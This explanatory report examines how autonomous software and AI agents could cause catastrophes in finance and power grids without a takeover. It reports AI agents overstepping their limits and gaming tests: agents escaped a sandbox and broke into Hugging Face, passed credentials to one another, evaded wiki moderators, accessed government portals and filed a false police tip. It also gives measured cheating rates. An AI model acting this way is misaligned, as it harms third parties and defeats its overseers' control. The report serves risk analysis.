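# Catastrophes without a takeover: autonomous software in financial and power systems

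## What is a catastrophe without a takeover?

Banks, stock exchanges and electricity companies have let computers act on their own for decades. Trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone can follow, and the digital relays that protect a power line disconnect it before an operator has read the alarm. More recently, firms have begun to give longer and vaguer jobs to software built on general AI models. Much of the public debate about AI's dangers concerns a *takeover*, an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over what humans can decide. But software could do great damage without gaining such control. It could stop a country's payments or black out a region, and people would still be able to investigate and change the rules afterwards. A *non-takeover catastrophe* is large-scale harm from autonomous software that leaves humans in charge afterwards. Finance and electricity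 are natural places to look for one because so much else depends on them.

*Autonomous software* is a program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The definition deliberately covers both a twenty-year-old trading algorithm that sells whenever a price drops below a set level and the relay on the power line. An *AI agent* is autonomous software built on a general AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a database login. A bank might ask an agent to sort out the day's failed payments, and the agent would read the records, write to the other banks and reissue the transfers. A utility might ask one to plan next month's maintenance and book the line outages. Nobody can read an agent's decision rules from its code the way an engineer can read the old algorithm's selling rule.

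Whether a takeover has happened does not depend on how many people are hurt. If AI systems ran a country's central bank and power grid, and officials could no longer overrule them or switch them off, that would be a takeover even if the power stayed on and nobody lost money. Now suppose an agent's bad orders froze the country's payments for a week, or blacked out its largest city in a heatwave. If staff then removed the agent and returned to manual operation, this would be a catastrophe without a takeover, even if thousands of people had died.

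### Three routes to harm

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) reviews many schemes for classifying AI risks, such as "misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks", and finds the classification fairly subjective. For banks and power grids, it is enough to distinguish three routes by which software comes to act against human interests.

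Autonomous software can cause a catastrophe without a takeover by malfunctioning. For example, a trading program might read a price in pounds as a price in pence and offer a fund's shares at a hundredth of their value. A program that schedules generators might mistake a zero reading from a broken meter for low demand and schedule too little generation, leaving a city short of power.

An AI agent can also pursue its task in a way nobody intended, even when nothing has broken. An agent told to cut a bank's funding costs might do so by lending out the cash the bank keeps for emergencies. An agent told to reduce the number of alarms in a grid control room might raise the threshold that triggers them. These are *misaligned actions*, meaning actions by an AI agent that its developer or user did not intend and would reject.

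A person can also direct autonomous software to do harm. For example, a thief could use an agent to empty accounts, or a hostile state could use one to open a utility's circuit breakers.

Two distinctions from Chin's paper separate these routes: whether anybody intended the harm, and whether the model failed at something people want or succeeded at something they do not want. A malfunction is an unintended failure, a misaligned shortcut is an unintended success, and misuse is usually an intended success. Better models should malfunction less often, but they may not take fewer shortcuts, because a more capable agent may find more ways to satisfy the letter of an instruction. Checking customers' identities, which Chin lists among the measures against misuse, does not prevent an honest bank's agent from malfunctioning or taking a misaligned shortcut.

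In a real incident, it can be hard to tell a malfunction from a shortcut. An agent that deletes a ledger may have misread its instructions, or it may have deleted the ledger because an empty one contains no errors. An investigator may never determine which happened. The action is misaligned either way, because the agent's owner would reject it.

The rest of this report is mainly about malfunction and unintended pursuit. It includes misuse because successful attacks are good evidence of what software can do. If a criminal's agent can break into a utility's network, the same agent could also do so during a task that nobody intended to lead there. But the criminal also picks the target and keeps the agent working on it, so a successful attack is poor evidence of how often software would do such a thing unprompted.

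### How a small fault becomes a large one

Some harm has no single culprit. A market may collapse because thousands of trading programs sell as prices fall, even though each does exactly what its owner intended. Chin draws here on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in systems both very complex and tightly coupled, minor failures will sometimes interact in ways no one foresaw. The result can be a disaster even where each component appears to work as designed.

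One mechanism is the *cascade*, a failure in which each part that fails overloads or disables the next. Suppose three identical power lines together carry 240 megawatts to a town, 80 on each, and each can safely carry 110. If a tree brings one down, the other two must carry 120 each. That exceeds their limit, so protective relays disconnect a second line. The third must then carry all 240, so it fails too and the town loses power. Had the town been drawing 210 megawatts, the two surviving lines would have carried 105 each and the town would have kept its power. In general, *n* identical lines with a safe limit of *c* each survive the loss of one only if the total load is no more than (*n* − 1) × *c*, which for this town is 220 megawatts. The outcome here depends on how much slack the system had at that moment, and very little on the size of the first fault. Banks can fail the same way. One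 bank defaults on a $10 billion debt to a second bank with $8 billion in capital, the second then defaults on a third, and so on until the losses reach a lender with enough capital to absorb them.

In a *common-mode failure*, many parts fail together because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw. For example, if ten banks screen payments for fraud with the same AI model, a faulty update could make the model treat every payment as fraudulent. All ten would freeze their customers' money on the same morning, even though no bank's failure caused another's. If ten separate screening systems each fail independently on one day in a thousand, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is one in 10<sup>30</sup>. That chance rises to one in a thousand if all ten depend on a shared component that fails that often.

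The two mechanisms can also compound each other. When the three power lines carry a total of 210 megawatts, they can withstand the loss of any one line. But if the relays on two of the lines run the same software and a bug disconnects both at once, the remaining line has to carry all 210 megawatts, and its limit is 110. Planning for the loss of a single part doesn't protect a system when several parts fail together.

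### A ladder of severity

People use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. Three American states have written the lowest threshold in the table into law. The threshold for a national disaster is a rough working figure, because no standard one exists.

| Level | Where the line falls |
|---|---|
| Legal catastrophe (California, New York, Illinois) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
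| National disaster | Thousands of deaths, or losses of around 1% of a country's yearly output |
| Global catastrophe | Death of 10% of humanity, a line common in forecasting studies: more than 800 million people |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential |

These levels are far apart. A threshold of 800 million people is sixteen million times as high as one of 50. The United States produces a billion dollars of output in about a quarter of an hour, whereas 1% of its annual output is about $300 billion. Writers on AI also use different levels. Chin's example of a catastrophic risk is "several million fatalities", which is far above the legal threshold and far below the global one. So two people who disagree about whether AI agents in the power grid pose a "catastrophic" risk may agree about the grid and differ only in what they mean by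 "catastrophic".

The top level is existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He grades risks by their scope (how many people they affect), their intensity (how badly they affect each person) and their probability. A risk is *endurable* if those it strikes can recover or find ways to cope, and *terminal* if it destroys them or cripples them for good. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom classes global recessions, "even major ones", and a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, but adds that this does not make them acceptable.

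Non-takeover catastrophes are almost all endurable, partly by definition, because extinction would leave no humans in charge. One could become existential only by causing a collapse from which people never recovered, or by acting as a *risk factor*, making other catastrophes more likely or worse. Bostrom argues that trial and error is useless against existential risks because nobody gets to learn from the error. After a blackout or a market crash, people can learn from what went wrong, provided that somebody writes it down and the right people read it.

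### What the legal line counts

That makes the lowest level more important than its size suggests, because it helps determine which incidents a company must report. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which has two parts. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also have done at least one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that was a cyberattack or that would, in a human, be murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evaded the control of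 its developer or user. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm of this kind, within 15 days of discovering it.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of harm and the same list as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 to bring the act into line with California's. The amended text of the New York State Senate bill takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers will then have 72 hours to report incidents in New York. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition as virtually identical.

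The threshold of 50 is arbitrary. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, and a comparison on the legal news site Mondaq lists 100 or more deaths for the RAISE Act as New York first passed it. Halving the number probably matters less than the rest of the wording, as a few cases show.

Suppose an AI agent at a large broker sets off a wave of selling that reduces the value of shares by $500 billion, and prices stay down. California and New York both exclude losses in the value of equity from property damage, so the fall in shares would count as zero on the property test. If the same agent had instead tricked customers out of $1.1 billion in cash with no one supervising it, the theft would very likely count, because "property" includes intangible property, even though the loss in share value is some 450 times larger. The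 exclusion has a clear rationale, since share prices fall often and for many reasons, and without it any bad week on the stock market might become a legal catastrophe. It is less clear whether a fall in bond prices would count, because the exclusion mentions only equity.

Next, suppose a utility gives an agent full authority to operate switches, the agent acts on a faulty reading, and 200 people die in the blackout. The toll is four times the legal threshold, but the agent made a mistake within its permissions. It did not attack any computers, evade anyone's control or, as far as criminal law can be applied to it, commit murder, and manslaughter is not on the list. The deaths might still be reportable under a separate heading, "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", for which a single injury is enough, but neither statute defines loss of control. This gap is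 odd because the California legislature's own findings name malfunctions alongside malicious uses as sources of catastrophic risk. If the program at fault were an ordinary control program and no frontier model had played a part, neither law would apply, however many people died.

The last case is a real one from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the earlier, broader SB 1047, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity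 incidents*.

It seems a mistake to use one number both to define a catastrophe and to decide what a government needs to hear about. There is a case for a high threshold, since an office that receives a report of every odd thing an agent does will soon stop reading them. But Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, conclude that California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and entered external databases without authorization, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential.

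## What have AI agents already done against their operators' intentions?

Most public knowledge of misaligned actions by AI agents comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, disclosed a series of cases in which their agents had reached real computer systems that nobody meant them to touch. Most of the agents were taking tests or doing training exercises at the time. Their tasks did not involve finance or electricity, but how the incidents unfolded and how long they took to become known are relevant to what a bank or a utility could expect.

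### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which fell below California's reporting threshold. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must find a flaw in a program and build a working attack on it. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that are included in its customers' versions. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the exercises turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents looked for the answers elsewhere.

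Agents reached the public internet on July 8. They inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the exercises, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into the systems that serve its users. They ran their own code on 41 components of its dataset service, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. In its first announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), Hugging Face reported "tens of thousands of automated actions". The agents were looking for solutions and had no reason to destroy anything. By OpenAI's account, the damage was mostly exposed secrets and a lot of cleanup.

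The agents ran separately, and nobody had set them up to cooperate. They began leaving notes in May, when one that could not access a file it needed wrote in a shared internal service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. By July they were posting credentials there so that later runs could use the access an earlier one had gained. Separate environments should have kept one failure from leading to another, but they no longer did.

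OpenAI had several chances to catch this early. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the volume of the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber tests on July 7, but agents got out again the next day.

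Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had had a break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, after another alarm, the two companies compared the credentials each had found and realized they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

The July 4 outage may be the most instructive part of the story for anyone who runs a payment system. It seems to have been a side effect of heavy traffic generated for another purpose, which was enough to bring down a service that other work depended on.

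OpenAI describes the episode as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents to coincide. It later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This is good evidence that stripped-down testing exaggerates the danger of the product on sale. It is weaker evidence about an agent that a bank builds itself and runs with its own instructions, and a hundredfold drop in the rate would not reduce the number of compromises if the number of runs also rose a hundredfold.

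### Eighteen thousand posts on a wiki

Meanwhile, other OpenAI agents were posting messages on DseWiki, a dormant wiki for German-speaking programmers. Their task was several rounds of timed web research, and they had permission to read the internet but not to write to it. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to swap answers, research and tips for evading their restrictions. A research group called Collusion found the agents and counted 18,000 posts, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). TechSpot reports that the group's published dataset is smaller, with 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages under 3,103 agent names. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, which is weak evidence by itself, but OpenAI's statement of September 5 also called them "our agents".

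According to a timeline that the software developer Simon Willison drew from the researchers' report, a moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and removed them as spam. From June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, agents detected the pattern and posted backup copies. The activity stopped on June 22, and Willison presumes OpenAI had shut the agents down, but there was one last burst at the start of July.

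The researchers came across all this only in late August. If Willison is right about June 22, OpenAI had known for more than two months before it said anything. In its September statement, the company conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents. Within hours of the first news report, volunteers began finding more sites that agents had used, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes.

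The damage was a cluttered wiki and some of a moderator's time. The newsletter Import AI (2026) ranks the episode as "less severe, but worrying nonetheless", which seems right. It is worrying because thousands of agents did the same forbidden thing over the same few weeks and told each other how to do it.

In June, another OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, while doing a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The Australian government made this public in September. OpenAI did not know about it for months, according to *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026), and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation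 "obviously unacceptable".

### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's most serious cases also came from security tests. Its 2026 paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases in which its model Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

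The four cases were partly honest errors. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, the model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic adds that in some of the cases the models tried to stop the task.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these cases, which it disclosed on July 30. The scan missed a fourth case, from January, that came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

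Four in 481 million transcripts is less than one in a hundred million. The rate was far higher when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the internet switched on and the safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations. The two figures measure different things, since most of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. Still, the rate at which agents "go rogue" can differ by a factor of millions depending on the conditions, which a single quoted rate leaves out.

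A batch of milder cases came in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

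Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that agents sent the State Department about 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, after the practice sites they were supposed to use failed to load. Another case began on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. The model submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police page that asked the public for information about unsolved murders.

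The tip was marked as spam, and no detective seems to have acted on it. Anthropic told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the event. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and pointed out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

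The tip did little harm because the recipient discarded it, not because of anything the agent did. A payment system offers less protection, because it is built to carry out any correctly formatted instruction from an authorized account.

### How often agents cheat

Nobody knows how many incidents went unseen, so the known ones cannot show how common such behavior is. Tests can give a rate, at least for the situations they contain. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. This cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary to get the job done. The table lists some of the 20 models tested, with the expected number of cheating runs per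 million for each.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 41,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 80,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | 186,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | 509,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 628,000 |

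The worst model cheats about 80 times as often as the best, but even the best model's rate is high for software that acts without supervision. If each run has a 0.8% chance of cheating and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one cheat in *n* runs is 1 − 0.992<sup>*n*</sup>. This passes one half at 87 runs, which a large bank could complete in a few hours.

The lowest rates are also based on few events. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. Five runs of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would mean cheating in just one. There were presumably more runs, because 1.1% of 125 is not a whole number, but the gap between the top two models could easily be chance. AISI, which measures cheating in its own security tests, treats its rates as lower bounds because its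 automated monitor may miss some cases.

It is doubtful that agents misbehave independently of one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

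So agents that can see each other's work may cheat far more often than they do alone. Even if the average stayed at 8,000 in a million, the cheats would cluster. Suppose a company runs its million tasks in 10,000 teams of 100. It could get 8,000 cheats scattered across the teams, or 80 teams in which every agent cheats. A supervisor who samples a few runs from each team would probably find the 80 bad teams quickly, but by then each team might have done a hundred times as much damage in one place as a single cheat would. This is a common-mode failure, as defined earlier, that spreads from agent to agent.

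### From cheating to damage

Cheating in a test scenario harms nobody. In one Gray Swan scenario, as Faisal describes it, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The other team was fictional, but a real one might have lost an afternoon's work, or nothing if somebody had kept a copy.

The number of losses is the number of cheats multiplied by the share that touch anything valuable, and then by the share of those that nobody reverses in time. If, purely for illustration, the first share is one in a hundred and the second is one in ten, the 8,000 cheats in a million runs would lead to eight losses. Either guess could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

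User complaints give a rough idea of how much harm misbehaving agents do. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts and uses an AI classifier to grade them. The classifier rated 40.7% as doing no real damage and 38.1% as causing a loss the user could recover. Another 17.1% did real harm, and 3.4%, or 121 reports, involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved, so the figures don't measure how often a run causes harm. They do suggest that most misbehavior does little harm, but a small share does serious harm.

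*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the less comforting view stated in its title. The Hugging Face case supports this view, because that break-in was itself cheating on a test. AISI also warns, as The Decoder reports, that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often than before. For example, a strong model can obtain the answers to a test that a weak model would have to make up.

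None of the agents in these incidents appears to have aimed to cause destruction. According to Anthropic, Claude never left its assigned exercises or tried to hide evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled before the July disclosures, contains no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident "if applied". But monitoring helps only if staff act on its alarms, and they let ExploitGym continue after the one on June 27.

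Narrow aims like these can still be dangerous, depending on what the agent must do to achieve them. The agents in the worst cases were mostly trying to get information, and copying a file leaves the original intact. But an agent that needs to balance a ledger or return a voltage reading to normal has to change something. With the same persistence, it could move money or open a switch, even if it had no more malice than an agent looking up test answers.

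None of these incidents caused a loss inside a bank, a stock exchange or an electricity utility. In the week the wiki story broke, human saboteurs attacked two substations in the German power grid. According to Machine, one of the attacks took 4,200 megawatts of generation offline, though the wider supply stayed stable.

But the absence of a financial or electrical case is weak evidence that agents are safe in those systems. The developers searched mainly their own tests and training, and would probably have missed an agent working inside a bank. A bank that caught an agent misdirecting payments would have good reasons to keep quiet. The bank would probably catch the agent sooner than Anthropic caught the false tip, because banks reconcile their accounts every day and missing money would make the totals disagree. An agent that altered the records to make the totals agree would be harder to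 find.

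## How could trading and banking software cause a financial crisis?

Autonomous software was losing money in financial markets long before AI agents existed. Usually the program's owner bears the loss, whoever traded with it gains, and no one else is affected. In a financial crisis, losses force banks, funds or their lenders to do things that cause further losses, until sound businesses cannot borrow or get paid. A software fault could start this process by forcing investors who have borrowed money to sell, by driving away the firms that normally buy when others sell, or by setting off a rush of withdrawals from a bank. These dangers are older than computers, but software changes how many people act at once and how quickly.

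### Forced selling

An investor's *leverage* is the value of its assets divided by its own money. Suppose a group of hedge funds holds $100 billion of bonds, bought with $10 billion of its own money and $90 billion of borrowed money. Its leverage is 10, the most its lenders allow.

If the price of the bonds falls by 2%, the bonds are worth $98 billion and the funds' own money shrinks from $10 billion to $8 billion. At a leverage of 10, funds with $8 billion of their own money can hold only $80 billion of bonds, so they must sell $18 billion. In general, funds with assets *A* and target leverage *L* must sell (*L* − 1)*A*δ after a price fall of δ.

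Those sales push the price down again. If each $1 billion sold lowers the price by λ = 0.05%, selling $18 billion lowers it by a further 0.9%, which forces another round of sales. Each round is *g* times the size of the one before, where *g* = λ(*L* − 1)*A*, or 0.45 here. The rounds add up to a total fall of about δ/(1 − *g*), or 3.6%.

Now suppose that funds managed in the same way hold twice as many bonds. No fund is taking more risk than before and the initial shock is still 2%, but *g* doubles to 0.9, so the formula gives a fall of 20%.

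That figure is too high because the formula keeps *A* fixed while the funds sell. A fund that has sold a fifth of its bonds has fewer to sell in the next round. The last column of the table uses a value of *A* recalculated after every round.

| Bonds held by funds run the same way | *g* at the start | Total fall by the formula | Total fall if *A* shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.45 | 3.6% | 3.4% |
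| $150 billion | 0.675 | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| $200 billion | 0.9 | 20% | 6.6% |

With this correction, doubling the assets roughly doubles the fall. But λ can also change, because it depends on how many buyers there are, and buyers tend to leave in a panic. Doubling λ raises *g* as much as doubling *A* does. If *g* stays at 1 or above, selling keeps causing more selling until the funds have nothing left or somebody else steps in to buy.

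The formula does not include speed, so the calculated fall is the same whether software completes every round in a minute or managers take a month. In practice, a pension fund that would buy cheap bonds needs time to notice them and get approval, so fast selling meets fewer buyers and λ is higher. AI agents could also raise *A* if many funds adopted the same model and all sold at once on its recommendation, in which case a common-mode failure would be driving a cascade.

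Forced selling of this kind happened several times in 2026. Leveraged exchange-traded funds promise investors a multiple of an index's daily return, so they have to sell after every fall to restore the multiple. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, reports that such funds amplified falls in South Korean share prices. Hedge funds also deepened the drop in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections by reducing their borrowing, and seem to have contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. The committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, found that these effects mostly did not spread to other markets. The sellers were ordinary funds, and the committee did not attribute any of the selling to AI agents.

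### When the buyers leave

Most people who sell a share sell it to a *market maker*, a firm that offers to buy and sell all day and earns the small gap between its two prices. A market maker might buy at $99.99, sell at $100.01 and try to end the day holding nothing. This works while buyers and sellers arrive in similar numbers. When sellers far outnumber buyers, the market maker accumulates shares that are losing value, so its software lowers the price it offers or stops offering to buy.

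The best known example is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the US regulators of shares and futures (the SEC and the CFTC), prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken the company more than five hours.

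High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. These trades counted as volume, so the mutual fund's program sold faster. Other firms' systems paused because prices had moved past their built-in limits. The buy orders waiting in the futures market shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level, which corresponds to a sharp rise in λ in the formula.

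At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and futures prices began to recover. Individual shares took longer because many market makers had left the stock market too. Some shares in large companies sold for a cent, to traders who had posted placeholder bids they never expected anyone to accept. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. Most prices were back to reasonable levels by 3:00 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those before the plunge.

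The official account focuses on the mutual fund's order. In 2015, US prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose fake orders had added to the selling pressure that day. He later pleaded guilty. How much he contributed is still disputed, but nobody disputes that the buyers disappeared.

### A program that could not stop

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, had a simpler accident on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new trading software to one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an abandoned function, and the eighth server still contained that function. When the market opened, that server began sending orders to fill customers' requests. It kept sending them even after those requests had been filled, because it no longer had a working count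 of the shares it had already bought or sold.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. This left it owning $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which spread the fault to those servers as well.

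Neither accident became a crisis. Knight's loss fell mainly on Knight, and the firms on the other side of its trades kept their gains. Investors put in $400 million within days to keep it trading, and a competitor took it over the following year. The Flash Crash wiped out a lot of value on paper for about 20 minutes, but the companies whose shares had collapsed were as profitable as before, so anyone who realized this could profit by buying. Software faults often produce plainly wrong prices, which attract buyers.

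Even a brief crash can permanently damage a leveraged investor. A fund with a leverage of 10 loses 90% of its own money in a 9% fall. If its lender sells its holdings at the bottom, the fund gains nothing from a recovery 20 minutes later. Lenders often revalue a fund's holdings only once or a few times a day, which gives prices time to recover. Cryptocurrency exchanges use software that closes losing positions within seconds. On October 10, 2025, they closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions in about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Banks had lent little against those positions, so the losses mostly stayed within the crypto market. Automatic selling at that speed would be far more dangerous in the market for government bonds, which banks and pension funds everywhere use as collateral.

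### Bank runs

A bank lends its depositors' money for years while promising them that they can withdraw it at any time. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) why this arrangement can collapse even if the bank's loans are good.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000 in a bank. The bank puts the money into a project that returns $1.50 for each dollar left in until next year, but only $1 for each dollar taken out early. The bank promises $1,100 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need cash early withdraw, the bank pays them $27,500 and the remaining $72,500 grows to $108,750, which is $1,450 for each of the other 75. Those 75 wait because they would get only $1,100 by withdrawing early.

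But if 73 people withdraw, the bank pays out $80,300 and only $19,700 is left to grow. The 27 people who waited get about $1,094 each, less than the $1,100 they could have withdrawn. So anyone who expects 73 withdrawals is better off withdrawing too, and after 90 the bank has less than one full payment left. Either outcome can happen because depositors expect it of one another, even if they are neither foolish nor misinformed about the loans.

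Suppose 48 of the 75 patient depositors use the same AI agent to manage their savings, and the agent misreads a news story and withdraws their money. With the 25 depositors who needed cash, 73 have now withdrawn. Withdrawing is now the right choice for everyone else too, including people who have no agent and know the story is false.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in much this way in March 2023, without AI agents. On March 8, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. By the following morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for another $100 billion. In 2008, by comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $16.7 billion over ten days.

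The bank's customers were mostly technology companies, and many took advice from the same small group of venture capital investors. When some of those investors told them to withdraw their money, a large share of the deposits left at once. A widely used AI agent could similarly prompt many households to withdraw their savings at the same time, even though they don't normally talk to each other.

In a speech in Milan on November 16, 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that AI agents might move deposits automatically when they detect a better interest rate elsewhere or a sign of strain at a bank, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Agents could do this without malfunctioning. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that he included legitimate agents acting for real customers among those that could overwhelm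 traditional safeguards.

*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that this will happen soon, including technical hurdles and the inertia of depositors. Many people leave savings in an account that pays almost nothing when they could easily switch to a better one, and they may not bother to set up an agent either. But inertia could later have the opposite effect. If a popular app began moving spare cash to the best rate by default, it would move the money of people who never change their settings.

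Deposit insurance solves only part of the problem. In the United States it covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households would have no reason to withdraw their money from a failing one. But most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the limit, and an agent seeking higher interest would move insured deposits as readily as uninsured ones. A bank that pays 1% on $100 billion of deposits would have to spend another $3 billion a year to match a rival that pays 4%. If it could not afford that, it would lose deposits and have to sell assets, and the sales might reveal losses that frighten uninsured customers.

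### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

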